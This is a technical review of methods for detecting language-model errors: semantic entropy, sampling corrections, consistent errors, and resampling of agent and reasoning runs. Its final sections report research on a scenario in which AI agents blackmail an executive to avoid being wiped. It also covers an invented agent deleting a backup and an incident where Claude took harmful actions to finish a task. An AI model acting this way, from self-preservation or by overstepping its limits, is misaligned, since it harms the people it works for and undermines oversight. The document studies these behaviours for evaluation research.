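The count-based version did about as well as the probability-based one. Farquhar and colleagues describe these results as a lower bound on how well the score detects arbitrary errors, because the wrong answers also included consistent errors. They also conclude that arbitrary errors were a major share of all errors, since the score beat a classifier that can learn to spot other kinds. That conclusion may not hold for current models. The researchers also withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, partly to induce confabulations.

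Long passages need extra steps because two biographies of the same person can differ by covering different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write 21 short biographies and split them into 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim would answer, then answered each question three times. The score for a claim was the average semantic entropy over the six questions, with the original claim counted as an additional answer to each. This score detected false claims better than two methods that asked GPT-4 whether a claim was true. Most of the procedure's errors came from questions that did not address the main point of the claim.

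### Why ten answers usually give too low a score

A small sample tends to miss some meanings, so the measured entropy is too low on average. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time, for a true entropy of 0.69 nats. Two draws are equally likely to agree, for a measured entropy of zero, or differ, for 0.69, so the average is 0.35. With ten draws the average is 0.64. The shortfall is worse when there are many meanings. The entropy measured from ten draws can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, while 50 equally likely meanings have a true entropy of 3.91.

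McCabe and colleagues measured this on five open models by comparing count-based scores from ten answers with probability-based scores from 100. They then corrected the ten-answer scores with a method that ecologists use to allow for species missing from a sample. If f₁ groups contain only one answer, the groups seen so far cover an estimated share C of the total probability:

C = 1 − f₁ / n

The correction multiplies each group's share by C and gives extra weight to groups that a sample of this size could easily have missed:

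corrected entropy = −Σ C P(c) × ln(C P(c)) / (1 − (1 − C P(c))ⁿ)

For groups of 6, 3 and 1, C is 0.9 and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06 nats. McCabe and colleagues' version also uses entailment probabilities to estimate how many meanings the sample missed. On biomedical questions, where the uncorrected scores were least accurate, it reduced the mean squared error by 52% to 64%, depending on the model.

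A more accurate entropy estimate may improve error detection only slightly. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) introduced another correction and compared it with existing ones. In simulations with ten draws from 20 to 50 equally likely outcomes, the new correction reduced the typical error from 1.39 to 0.49. The paper then used the corrected scores to flag wrong answers from five language models. Most corrections beat ordinary semantic entropy, but the gains were smaller, and five of the methods had nearly identical AUROCs. The best method estimated the number of meanings instead of the entropy. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the questions, so underestimating entropy doesn't affect it if the ranking stays the same.

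This may also explain why *Anchor and Check* (2026) found that, on three models, ten samples flagged errors no better than five. An evaluator who only wants to rank prompts can therefore use few samples, but one who reports the entropy itself needs more. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes drawing more samples for each prompt until the estimate is good enough.

Semantic entropy scores are hard to compare when they come from different numbers of samples. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by ln k, where k is the number of samples, so that every score lies between 0 and 1, but the scores still depend on k. For the model that splits evenly between two answers, the average score is 0.50 with two samples, 0.28 with ten and about 0.15 with 100. Evaluators should use the same number of samples for every prompt they compare.

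### When the grouping is wrong

Splitting one meaning into two groups raises the entropy, and merging two meanings lowers it. In the example, splitting the group of 6 into 4 and 2 raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.28 nats, and merging the single answer into the group of 6 lowers it to 0.61. The merge is the more serious mistake if that single answer was the harmful dose, because the unwanted behaviour then disappears from the counts.

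Farquhar and colleagues give an example of harmful splitting. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. For the biographies, the researchers used a looser rule that grouped two answers if either entailed the other and they didn't contradict each other. That rule would merge the two dates, but it can also group answers that contradict each other. If "1998" came first, "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998" could both join its group.

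McCabe and colleagues checked the groupings against a person's judgement, using GPT-4o mini's answers to questions with several valid answers. Two entailment methods agreed with the person on 84% and 85% of pairs of answers when the person found more than one meaning among the answers to a question, and on 80% and 89% when the person found only one. Some questions whose answers all meant the same thing would therefore have had a semantic entropy above zero.

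Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that the main weakness of such methods is how they compare answers. On a scale where 1 means that two answers have the same meaning, standard entailment models gave pairs like "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris" an average of only 0.29. General-purpose text-similarity models made the opposite error, giving 0.91 to pairs of answers that contradicted each other on the key fact.

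They trained a replacement on repeated answers from Llama-3.1-8B, treating two correct answers to a question as equivalent and a correct and an incorrect one as different. Over 18 combinations of models and datasets, it raised semantic entropy's average AUROC from 0.610 to 0.726. It also compared 20 answers in 0.03 seconds instead of 1.18, because it processes each answer once instead of testing pairs. Some of the gain in AUROC may reflect a weak baseline. The starting figure of 0.610 is well below the 0.790 reported by Farquhar and colleagues, who used different models and questions but also a different entailment test, which relied on GPT-3.5.

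The training also assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. If a question asks for any animal that lives in the desert, a comparison model trained this way might put "camel" and "scorpion" in one group. That could help predict errors, but it would undercount the different answers the language model gives.

Grouping by entailment doesn't always help with short answers. When *Anchor and Check* replaced exact text matching with entailment on two trivia datasets, AUROC fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method that relied on agreement. In a check of 200 pairs that the entailment model had merged, 8% clearly should have been kept separate. An evaluator should read a sample of merged and separated pairs before relying on the counts.

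### Valid answers that differ

Semantic entropy can be high even when the answers are grouped perfectly and the model makes no mistakes. If a question has four valid answers and the model gives each a quarter of the time, the semantic entropy is 1.39 nats, which is higher than in the example with groups of 6, 3 and 1.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured the effect with 539 sets of matched questions. Each set had a version with one correct answer, a version that accepted any of several correct answers, and a version too vague to answer without clarification. The table shows semantic entropy's AUROC on the first two versions.

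| Model | One correct answer | Several valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.807 | 0.813 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.767 | 0.761 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.804 | 0.738 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.847 | 0.648 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.731 | 0.620 |

Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 had the two largest drops. The paper suggests that small models may have learned only one of the valid answers and repeat it, while larger ones have learned several and vary between them. If so, the score may become less useful on such questions as models learn more.

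On the vague questions, by contrast, models almost never asked for clarification and often settled on one interpretation, so their answers agreed and uncertainty scores were low. But vagueness can also make answers vary. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a question about a number of levels, where 256 and 21 were both valid answers depending on what was counted. A predictor based on semantic entropy estimated a 73.8% chance of error. On ambiguous questions, a simpler score often did better than semantic entropy.

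A similar weakness appears with newer models. *Why Don't You Know?* also tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which don't report token probabilities, using related measures such as the number of groups. On a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect, the score for the number of groups fell from 0.44 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4, and from 0.34 to −0.03 for GPT-5.6, when questions had several valid answers. The paper did not run count-based semantic entropy on these models, although that measure needs only sampled answers.

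One alternative, from *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024), is to assess whether each sampled answer is adequate, so that several good answers with different meanings don't count against the model. On next-word prediction, where many continuations are plausible, this worked better than the other measures tested, including semantic entropy. The method is close to measuring a behaviour probability, with "adequate answer" as the behaviour, and it depends on the judge in the same way.

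### Estimating the score from internal activity

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its semantic entropy is high or low. The probe works even before the model starts its answer. A probe trained directly on whether answers were correct was better at predicting wrong answers on familiar kinds of questions, but worse on kinds absent from training.

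*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared semantic entropy, computed from five samples, with probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, and the probes had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92. TruthfulQA is a hard test for semantic entropy because models often give the same misconception across samples.

Probes require access to the model's internal activity, so outside evaluators can generally use them only on open models. A probe also returns only a score, without grouping answers by meaning. It can help pick out prompts for closer study, but the evaluator still has to sample answers to learn which ones the model gives and how often.

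### Reporting the groups beside the score

The entropy formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so swapping a good answer with a bad one doesn't change the score. The table shows six possible results from ten answers to the painkiller question.

| Correct interval | Wrong interval | Harmful dose | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
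| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same score, although the harmful dose is the rarest answer in one and the most common in the other. The fourth row has a lower score than the third, yet only the fourth contains the harmful dose. An evaluator should therefore report the meaning of each group, its share of the answers, and a confidence interval for the share of any unwanted group. If one of ten sampled answers is harmful, the 95% interval for the harmful share is about 0.3% to 45%.

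Low scores need the same caution. If all ten answers agree, the estimated entropy is zero, but other meanings could still have a combined probability of up to 26%, by the limit calculated earlier for ten runs without a failure. If a single alternative answer had all of that 26%, the true entropy would be 0.57 nats.

The groups' shares depend on the decoding settings, so Farquhar and colleagues' top-p of 0.9 could hide a tail failure that users see at other settings. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Question Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* recommends tuning the temperature because, at a fixed temperature, a group's share can be a poor estimate of the chance that its answer is right. Estimating how often users get that answer is a different goal.

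Semantic entropy is most useful when there are too many prompts for someone to read every group of answers. An evaluator can sample each prompt a few times, rank the prompts by semantic entropy and read the groups for the highest-ranked ones. This will find many intermittent errors, along with questions that have several good answers, but it will miss any wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample.

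## How can an error that every sample repeats be recognised?

Sampling the same prompt again can't reveal a consistent error, because ten identical wrong answers form a single group with a semantic entropy of zero, just as ten identical right answers do. To recognise the error, an evaluator has to change the prompt or use other evidence, such as a reference answer, another model or the model's internal activity.

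### How badly agreement tests fail

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the failure on two sets of short factual questions, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA. Whenever a model's greedy answer was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 with no top-p cutoff. They called the error consistent if all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer, and intermittent otherwise.

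For each model, they then built two test sets with the same number of errors and the same number of right answers. The errors were all consistent in one set and all intermittent in the other. The table shows AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Consistent errors | Intermittent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
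| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The researchers sorted the errors by agreement, which is also what semantic entropy measures, and this largely explains the result for semantic entropy. Even a score below 0.5 is unsurprising, because if every consistent error has an entropy of zero, no wrong answer can have a higher entropy than a right one. If 8% of the right answers have an entropy above zero and the other 92% tie with the errors, the AUROC is 0.92/2 = 0.46. The results for the other three methods are more informative, because those methods don't compare samples with one another, yet they also did worse on consistent errors.

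The low sampling temperature probably made more errors look consistent. Suppose a single two-way choice decides the answer, and the model picks the wrong option 90% of the time at T = 1. At T = 0.5, it picks the wrong option 98.8% of the time, so the chance that 15 samples all repeat the error is about 83%, compared with about 21% at T = 1.

Tan and colleagues also counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer intermittent errors but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more, so consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. Long reasoning may increase that share further, since Althoubi found that it concentrates wrong answers.

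Newer models also repeat errors across samples. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions, usually with ten samples per question. All samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions the models got wrong, depending on the question set. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy's AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.62.

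The 99% figure probably overstates how often the model repeated itself. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by text similarity, which can be high even when two answers contradict each other on the key fact. The figure comes from questions about financial texts with easily confused names. On those questions, a score based on the degree of similarity between answers, rather than on groups, raised GPT-5.4's AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75. That score could not have helped if all the samples for each question had been identical, so some answers placed in the same group probably differed.

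*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives a stricter count, including only errors for which all ten samples had identical text. These made up about 12% of Llama-3-8B's errors on SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain. This training might help a product flag errors, but an evaluator who used it would be testing a different model.

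### Looking behind the probabilities

When all the answers agree, the token scores behind them may still differ between right and wrong answers. Softmax discards part of this information. Two tokens with scores of 20 and 18 get probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do two tokens with scores of 5 and 3. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, suggest that high raw scores are a sign of material the model saw often in training. They group the sampled answers by meaning, as for semantic entropy, and then calculate:

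U = (1/n) × Σ (−average raw score of the answer's tokens), over every answer in the group

Here n is the number of samples, and a lower U means a more reliable answer. Ma and colleagues tested the method on Chinese and English factual questions. The table covers only questions on which all samples agreed. Semantic entropy scores exactly 0.50 on these, because it gives every question the same value.

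| Model and questions | Agreed answers that were wrong | Semantic Energy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 44% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 25% | 0.62 |
| ERNIE-21B, Chinese | 23% | 0.59 |
| ERNIE-21B, English | 14% | 0.66 |

These gains are modest. A score of 0.67 means that a wrong answer looks more suspicious than a right one in about two out of three comparisons. Ma and colleagues compared the method only with semantic entropy, so the raw scores may add little to ordinary token probabilities. In Tan and colleagues' tests, average token probability scored between 0.46 and 0.63 on consistent errors, depending on the model and questions.

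The method also relies on a side effect of training. The usual training objective depends only on differences between scores, so it doesn't fix their overall level. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that raw scores reflect certainty only because of indirect constraints, such as the network's starting values. Hosted services generally don't return raw scores, which limits the method to open models.

Pawar and colleagues instead used token probabilities, combining the spread of probability over the top tokens with the variation in confidence between samples. When all samples fell into one group, this score was typically higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven question sets. But depending on the question set, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers scored as more certain than the median right answer, compared with about 50% for a score unrelated to correctness.

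### Certain errors on questions the model can answer

A model may repeat an error even when it has the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) looked for errors that models made with high certainty on questions they had already answered correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues showed each model three solved examples and a question, then collected one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5. They treated the model as knowing the answer only if all six responses matched the reference exactly.

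Simhi and colleagues then asked the same questions in a different setting. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. In another, a story about two students contained spelling mistakes and hinted that a mediocre mark would be enough. The models now got some of the questions wrong. The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy over ten samples at temperature 1. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain.

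The semantic entropy test was repeated on Mistral models at temperature 0.5 to check that this didn't depend on the temperature. Even more errors counted as certain, as expected, because samples agree more at lower temperatures. The errors are not an artefact of sampling at temperature 1, but the share that counts as certain depends on the temperature.

Some of the certain errors may be right answers. Two of the six examples printed in the paper are defensible. When asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, one model first named June Lockhart, from the 1965 series, and then Molly Parker, from the 2018 remake. Another model, asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, changed its answer from "biodiversity" to "species richness", which is the standard term. Models tend to be more certain when they are right, so right answers mislabelled as errors will be concentrated among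 the certain ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 recorded errors are certain. If 50 of the 1,000 are really right answers, and all 50 are certain, then 5% of all the recorded errors are mislabelled, compared with 25% of the certain ones.

In the follow-up study, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) checked 40 randomly selected errors by hand and found that only one was essentially correct. The rate of correct answers recorded as errors could be higher among those the model gave with high certainty. Models also made mistakes on questions that had passed the six-answer test, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. For example, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

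*HACK* also used activation steering to check whether the six-answer test reflects what a model has stored. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, in this case the average difference between the activity for right answers and for wrong ones. The pattern contains no facts about the question, so it should help mainly where the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions that had passed the test, and 5% to 7% of those on questions where all six answers had been wrong. This supports the test on average but can't settle an individual case, because steering failed to correct about four-fifths or more of the errors even on questions that had passed.

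### Rewording the question

Changing the decoding settings reshapes the probabilities the model assigns after a given prompt, whereas rewording the prompt makes the model compute new ones. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) used this difference to sort wrong answers by whether any variant of the prompt could correct them.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions without answer options. Each question had 30 paraphrases with no added hints. They combined these with three instructions that asked for a short answer and five decoding settings (greedy decoding, and temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7, each with a top-p of 0.80 or 0.95), which made 450 combinations per question. In another version of the test, they added a fourth instruction that told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table shows how the wrong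 answers divided with about ten variants.

| Result across the variants | Three instructions | With "I don't know" added |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer | 62% | 64% |
| None correct, at least one expression of uncertainty | 2% | 32% |
| None correct, no expression of uncertainty | 36% | 4% |

Most of the errors that survived every rewording moved out of the last row once one instruction allowed the model to admit uncertainty. An error may therefore look firm partly because the prompt demands an answer. However, a single "I don't know" under any variant moved an error into the middle row, even if the model gave a confident wrong answer under every other variant.

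Kim and colleagues found that about ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels. Those labels agreed with the labels from all 30 paraphrases with a kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some agreement was inevitable because the ten were among the 30. If only 3% of paraphrases produced the right answer, it would have about a 26% chance of appearing at least once in ten tries and about a 60% chance in 30.

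The labels helped predict which errors other methods could fix. Seven uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the errors they flagged when some variant had produced the right answer, and about 4% when none had. Methods that supplied outside knowledge did better on the errors that no variant corrected, fixing about 20% of them.

The methods were given only the original prompt, so the gap doesn't follow from the definitions. But any method that makes the model answer again has some chance of success if the right answer sometimes appears. Among errors that some variant corrected, the median share of variants with the right answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. A fair comparison would therefore include asking the question again, which would fix some of these errors by itself.

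### Two opposite uses of "confabulation"

These two studies define "confabulation" differently, though Yarin Gal is an author of both. Farquhar and colleagues use it only for wrong answers that change from sample to sample. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist under every variant of the prompt without any expression of uncertainty, and use "semantic illusion" for errors that at least one variant corrects.

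| What the model does | For the original prompt | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between right and wrong answers | Intermittent error | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Repeats one wrong answer, but a paraphrase corrects it | Consistent error | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Repeats one wrong answer under every variant | Consistent error | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
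| Gives a different wrong answer each time | Intermittent error | Confabulation | Confabulation |

Under both papers' definitions, an error would count as a confabulation only when the wrong answers keep changing and the right one never appears. "Semantic illusion" covers both consistent and intermittent errors, so Kim and colleagues' labels can't replace repeated sampling of the original prompt.

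### Does one right answer show that the model knows it?

Kim and colleagues treat the right answer as accessible to the model if at least one variant produces it. Meeting this criterion is weak evidence of knowledge, because each extra variant gives the model another chance to guess correctly. The table shows the probability of at least one correct guess if the guesses are independent.

| Chance of guessing right on each try | 10 tries | 30 tries |
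|---|---|---|
| 25% (four options) | 94% | 99.98% |
| 2% (50 equally plausible answers) | 18% | 45% |
| 0.1% (1,000 equally plausible answers) | 1% | 3% |

Real tries are not fully independent, since a model may repeat the same guess under most paraphrases. Kim and colleagues also avoided the worst case by asking questions without answer options. But an evaluator who applied their rule to a four-option test such as GPQA would count the model as knowing almost every answer.

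To check whether the paraphrases contained hints, Kim and colleagues measured how much each one changed the probability of the right answer. The average change was close to zero, which is good evidence against hints but doesn't rule out luck. It also raises the possibility that the original prompt would have produced the right answer just as often if the researchers had sampled it as many times.

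An evaluator can test whether a repeated error depends on the prompt's wording by drawing equal numbers of answers from the original prompt and from paraphrases of it, at the same decoding setting. If the right answer appears in 15 of 100 draws from each set, rewording made no visible difference and the error was intermittent from the start. If it appears in none of the 100 draws from the original prompt but in 15 of the 100 from the paraphrases, the original wording probably matters.

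Requiring more than one right answer reduces the chance that a model passes by luck. With four options, guessing produces nine or more right answers in 20 independent tries about 4% of the time. The evaluator should shuffle the options each time so that a preference for one letter doesn't look like knowledge. For questions without options, the evaluator can ask about similar invented subjects and count how often the model gives the same answer. If it names 1998 as the launch year of many invented companies, a correct "1998" for a real one is poor evidence that it knows the answer.

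Simhi and colleagues' stricter rule requires the greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5 all to be right. This excludes most questions on which the model's guesses vary, but a question can still pass if the model's most likely guess happens to be right. Suppose the answer depends on a single choice between two options, and the model picks the right one by guessing 70% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it picks that option about 84% of the time, so all five samples are right about 43% of the time. The greedy answer is also right, because it is always the more likely option, so the question then passes.

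A model that fails under every variant may still have the knowledge. Testing more variants can only move errors from "never corrected" to "sometimes corrected", so Kim and colleagues treat the share of never-corrected errors as an upper limit on how often the knowledge is inaccessible.

### What outside evidence can add

The most direct way to recognise a consistent error is to compare the samples with a reference answer, provided the reference is correct and complete. As the *Lost in Space* example shows, a faulty reference is most likely to show up among the errors that a model repeats with high certainty, so someone should read those errors.

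When no reference is available, another model can help reveal a repeated error, because different models often repeat different errors. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Part of this low overlap may be because the larger model makes fewer errors in general.

Comparing a model's answers with a second model's can reveal repeated errors, but it also flags some right answers. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, a model gives the same answer in every sample, and 20 of those answers are wrong. A second model repeats two of the 20 errors and matches 64 of the 80 right answers. The comparison flags 18 errors and 16 right answers, so almost half the flags are false. It also misses the two errors that both models share. More than two models can fail on the same question: in *Humanity's First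 Exam*, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant of one spatial question.

A model's internal activity gives a further signal, though Tan and colleagues' classifier was less accurate on consistent errors than on intermittent ones. It also performed worse when it was trained on a different dataset from the one it was tested on. On consistent errors in SciQ, its AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.79 when they trained it on SciQ and 0.73 when they trained it on TriviaQA.

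Another classifier was trained on the internal activity of a second model, which was given both the question and the answer. Combining the two classifiers raised the result from 0.79 to 0.87. In a test on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the size of the second model mattered most.

| Second model | First model's activity only | Second model's activity only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
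| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.825 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.825 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

With Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination gave the first model's activity no weight, so much of the gain may come from the larger model's better knowledge of the subject.

The second model needs only the text of the answer, so an evaluator can use an open model to check answers from a hosted one. But the classifier must be trained on examples marked right or wrong, so the evaluator still needs reference answers for similar questions.

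## What changes when the model reasons at length or acts in many steps?

Each step in a long run becomes part of the model's input for the next, so an early choice affects every later probability. A failure can therefore be rare among runs sampled from the start but typical among runs continued from an unlikely tenth step. Evaluators who report a failure's probability should say which point in the run it is measured from.

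### How errors compound

If a model has a 1% chance of an error at each step, and any error ruins the task, the chance of failure over 50 independent steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps H at which a model with accuracy p per step has an overall success rate of s:

H = ln s / ln p

With 99% accuracy per step, the success rate falls to 50% after about 69 steps, and with 99.9% after about 693. A long task can therefore be more likely to fail than succeed even when failure is rare at each step.

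The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needed no planning. In each turn, the model looked up the number for a given word and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its attempts. The more wrong totals the researchers put into the earlier turns, the lower the accuracy was at turn 100, so the steps were not independent. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned at length before answering.

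Differences between tasks also break the independence assumption. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 0.1% risk of failure at each step and the other half have a 5% risk. Each task's risk stays the same, but the average risk among the tasks still running falls from about 2.6% at the first step to 0.5% at step 51, because most of the high-risk tasks have already failed by then.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis in which the risk declined for every model. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of tasks with constant but different risks can produce the same pattern, so single runs of many tasks can't establish whether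 the risk declines within a task.

Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome. If the runs were independent, this would happen in about 60% of sets. Whether an agent failed thus depended heavily on the task, and less on bad luck at some step.

The error rate at a given step can depend on the length of the task. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which the short and long versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. An error rate measured on a short task may therefore be too low for a long one.

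### Resampling from a chosen point

To find where a run went wrong, an evaluator can keep its text up to a certain step, draw many continuations from there and count the failures. Doing this at successive steps gives a curve:

pᵢ = P(failure | prompt and steps 1 to i)

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to free space on a server, and the agent deletes the only backup. At step ten it had written, "This folder looks like an old copy." An evaluator then draws 100 continuations from each of five points in that run.

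| Text kept | Continuations that delete the backup |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 5 of 100 |
| Steps 1 to 5 | 4 of 100 |
| Steps 1 to 9 | 5 of 100 |
| Steps 1 to 10 | 80 of 100 |
| Steps 1 to 15 | 97 of 100 |

The sentence at step ten raises the probability that the model deletes the backup from 5% to 80%. The 95% intervals are about 2% to 11% before the sentence and 71% to 87% after it, so sampling noise can't explain the change. Deleting the backup is a tail failure when sampling starts from the prompt, but a modal failure when it starts after that sentence.

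The sentence's overall effect depends on how often the model writes it. If it appears in 5% of runs, it contributes 0.05 × 0.80, or four of the five percentage points of deletions. If it appears in only 1% of runs, it contributes 0.8 points, and preventing it would leave most of the deletions.

The evaluator chose this run because it failed, so its curve had to climb from 5% to 100%. The useful information is where and how steeply it climbs.

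*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposed that a single token can redirect the rest of the text, and found cases in GPT-3.5 where that token was only a space. With small samples, such turning points can appear where none exist. If the true probability of an outcome stays at 50% and each token gets 20 continuations, the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) drew up to 1,000 continuations per token and found that most of the jumps disappeared, leaving long flat stretches and a few sharp changes.

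Bigelow and colleagues then used this pattern to reduce the number of samples needed. Their method finds sharp changes and averages neighbouring estimates between them. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, it was as accurate as unaveraged estimates from about 3.3 times as many continuations. It was slightly less accurate than the raw counts around the largest changes, which evaluators are often trying to find. They tested only two models, both with 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions with fairly short reasoning.

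### Do stated reasons cause the action?

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that reading a single chain of reasoning can't show why a model acted as it did. A sentence in the chain may have caused the action, or the model may have been going to act that way anyway.

They tested this on a blackmail scenario that Anthropic published in 2025. An AI agent that handles a fictional company's email learns that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair, after reasoning that includes sentences like "My primary goal is survival."

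Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains that led to blackmail from each of four open models. They drew 100 continuations per sentence at temperature 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, and a judge model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. They defined a sentence's effect as the change in the distribution of outcomes when the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning in its place. They measured this change by KL divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical.

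A model may restate an idea after the evaluator has removed it, which hides the idea's effect. The researchers therefore removed the idea repeatedly and used only the continuations in which it never returned. Self-preservation sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other category, and had an effect of only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the unit is the nat, an effect of that size would shift the probabilities of two equally likely outcomes by two to four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing a threatening email, had larger effects.

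Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences were mostly rationalisations. The threat of being wiped may still have mattered, because it was in the prompt for every continuation, and testing its effect requires a different prompt. In Anthropic's experiments, models did not misbehave when they faced neither a threat nor a conflict between their goal and the company's plans, but a threat alone was enough to make some of them misbehave. Macar and colleagues also say their result is not definitive evidence about self-preservation, since text may not reflect what happens inside the model.

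The sentence that best predicts an outcome may have little influence on it. When Qwen3-8B screened job applicants in another of their tests, "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no causal effect, because earlier reasoning had settled the decision. *Thought Anchors* (2025), an earlier study of reasoning models, similarly found that sentences about planning or uncertainty mattered more than those that recalled facts or did calculations.

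Some failures build up over a chain of thought without a single decisive sentence. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint suggesting a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They picked 40 chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it, then removed the hint from the prompt and sampled 100 continuations after each sentence. The model gave the wrong answer more often as they kept more of the original reasoning, but the rise was usually gradual.

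noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes a real investigation in which the problem of stated reasons also came up. Relying on what Claude had written in its reasoning, Anthropic first attributed a set of cybersecurity incidents to a misconfiguration that had misled the model. After resampling the transcripts and running other tests, Anthropic concluded that Claude had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a task.

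### Hand-edited and resampled reasoning

Researchers often test a sentence's influence by writing one themselves and inserting it into the model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling, in which they drew candidate sentences from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern. The table shows how often the model continued as if the inserted sentence were not there.

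| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model's reasoning | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, the model ignored resampled sentences less often than any other kind of inserted sentence. Resampled sentences also changed the final decision more, in some cases eliminating the harmful behaviour, while the other kinds mostly had almost no effect. A researcher who used only handwritten sentences might have concluded that the reasoning hardly mattered.

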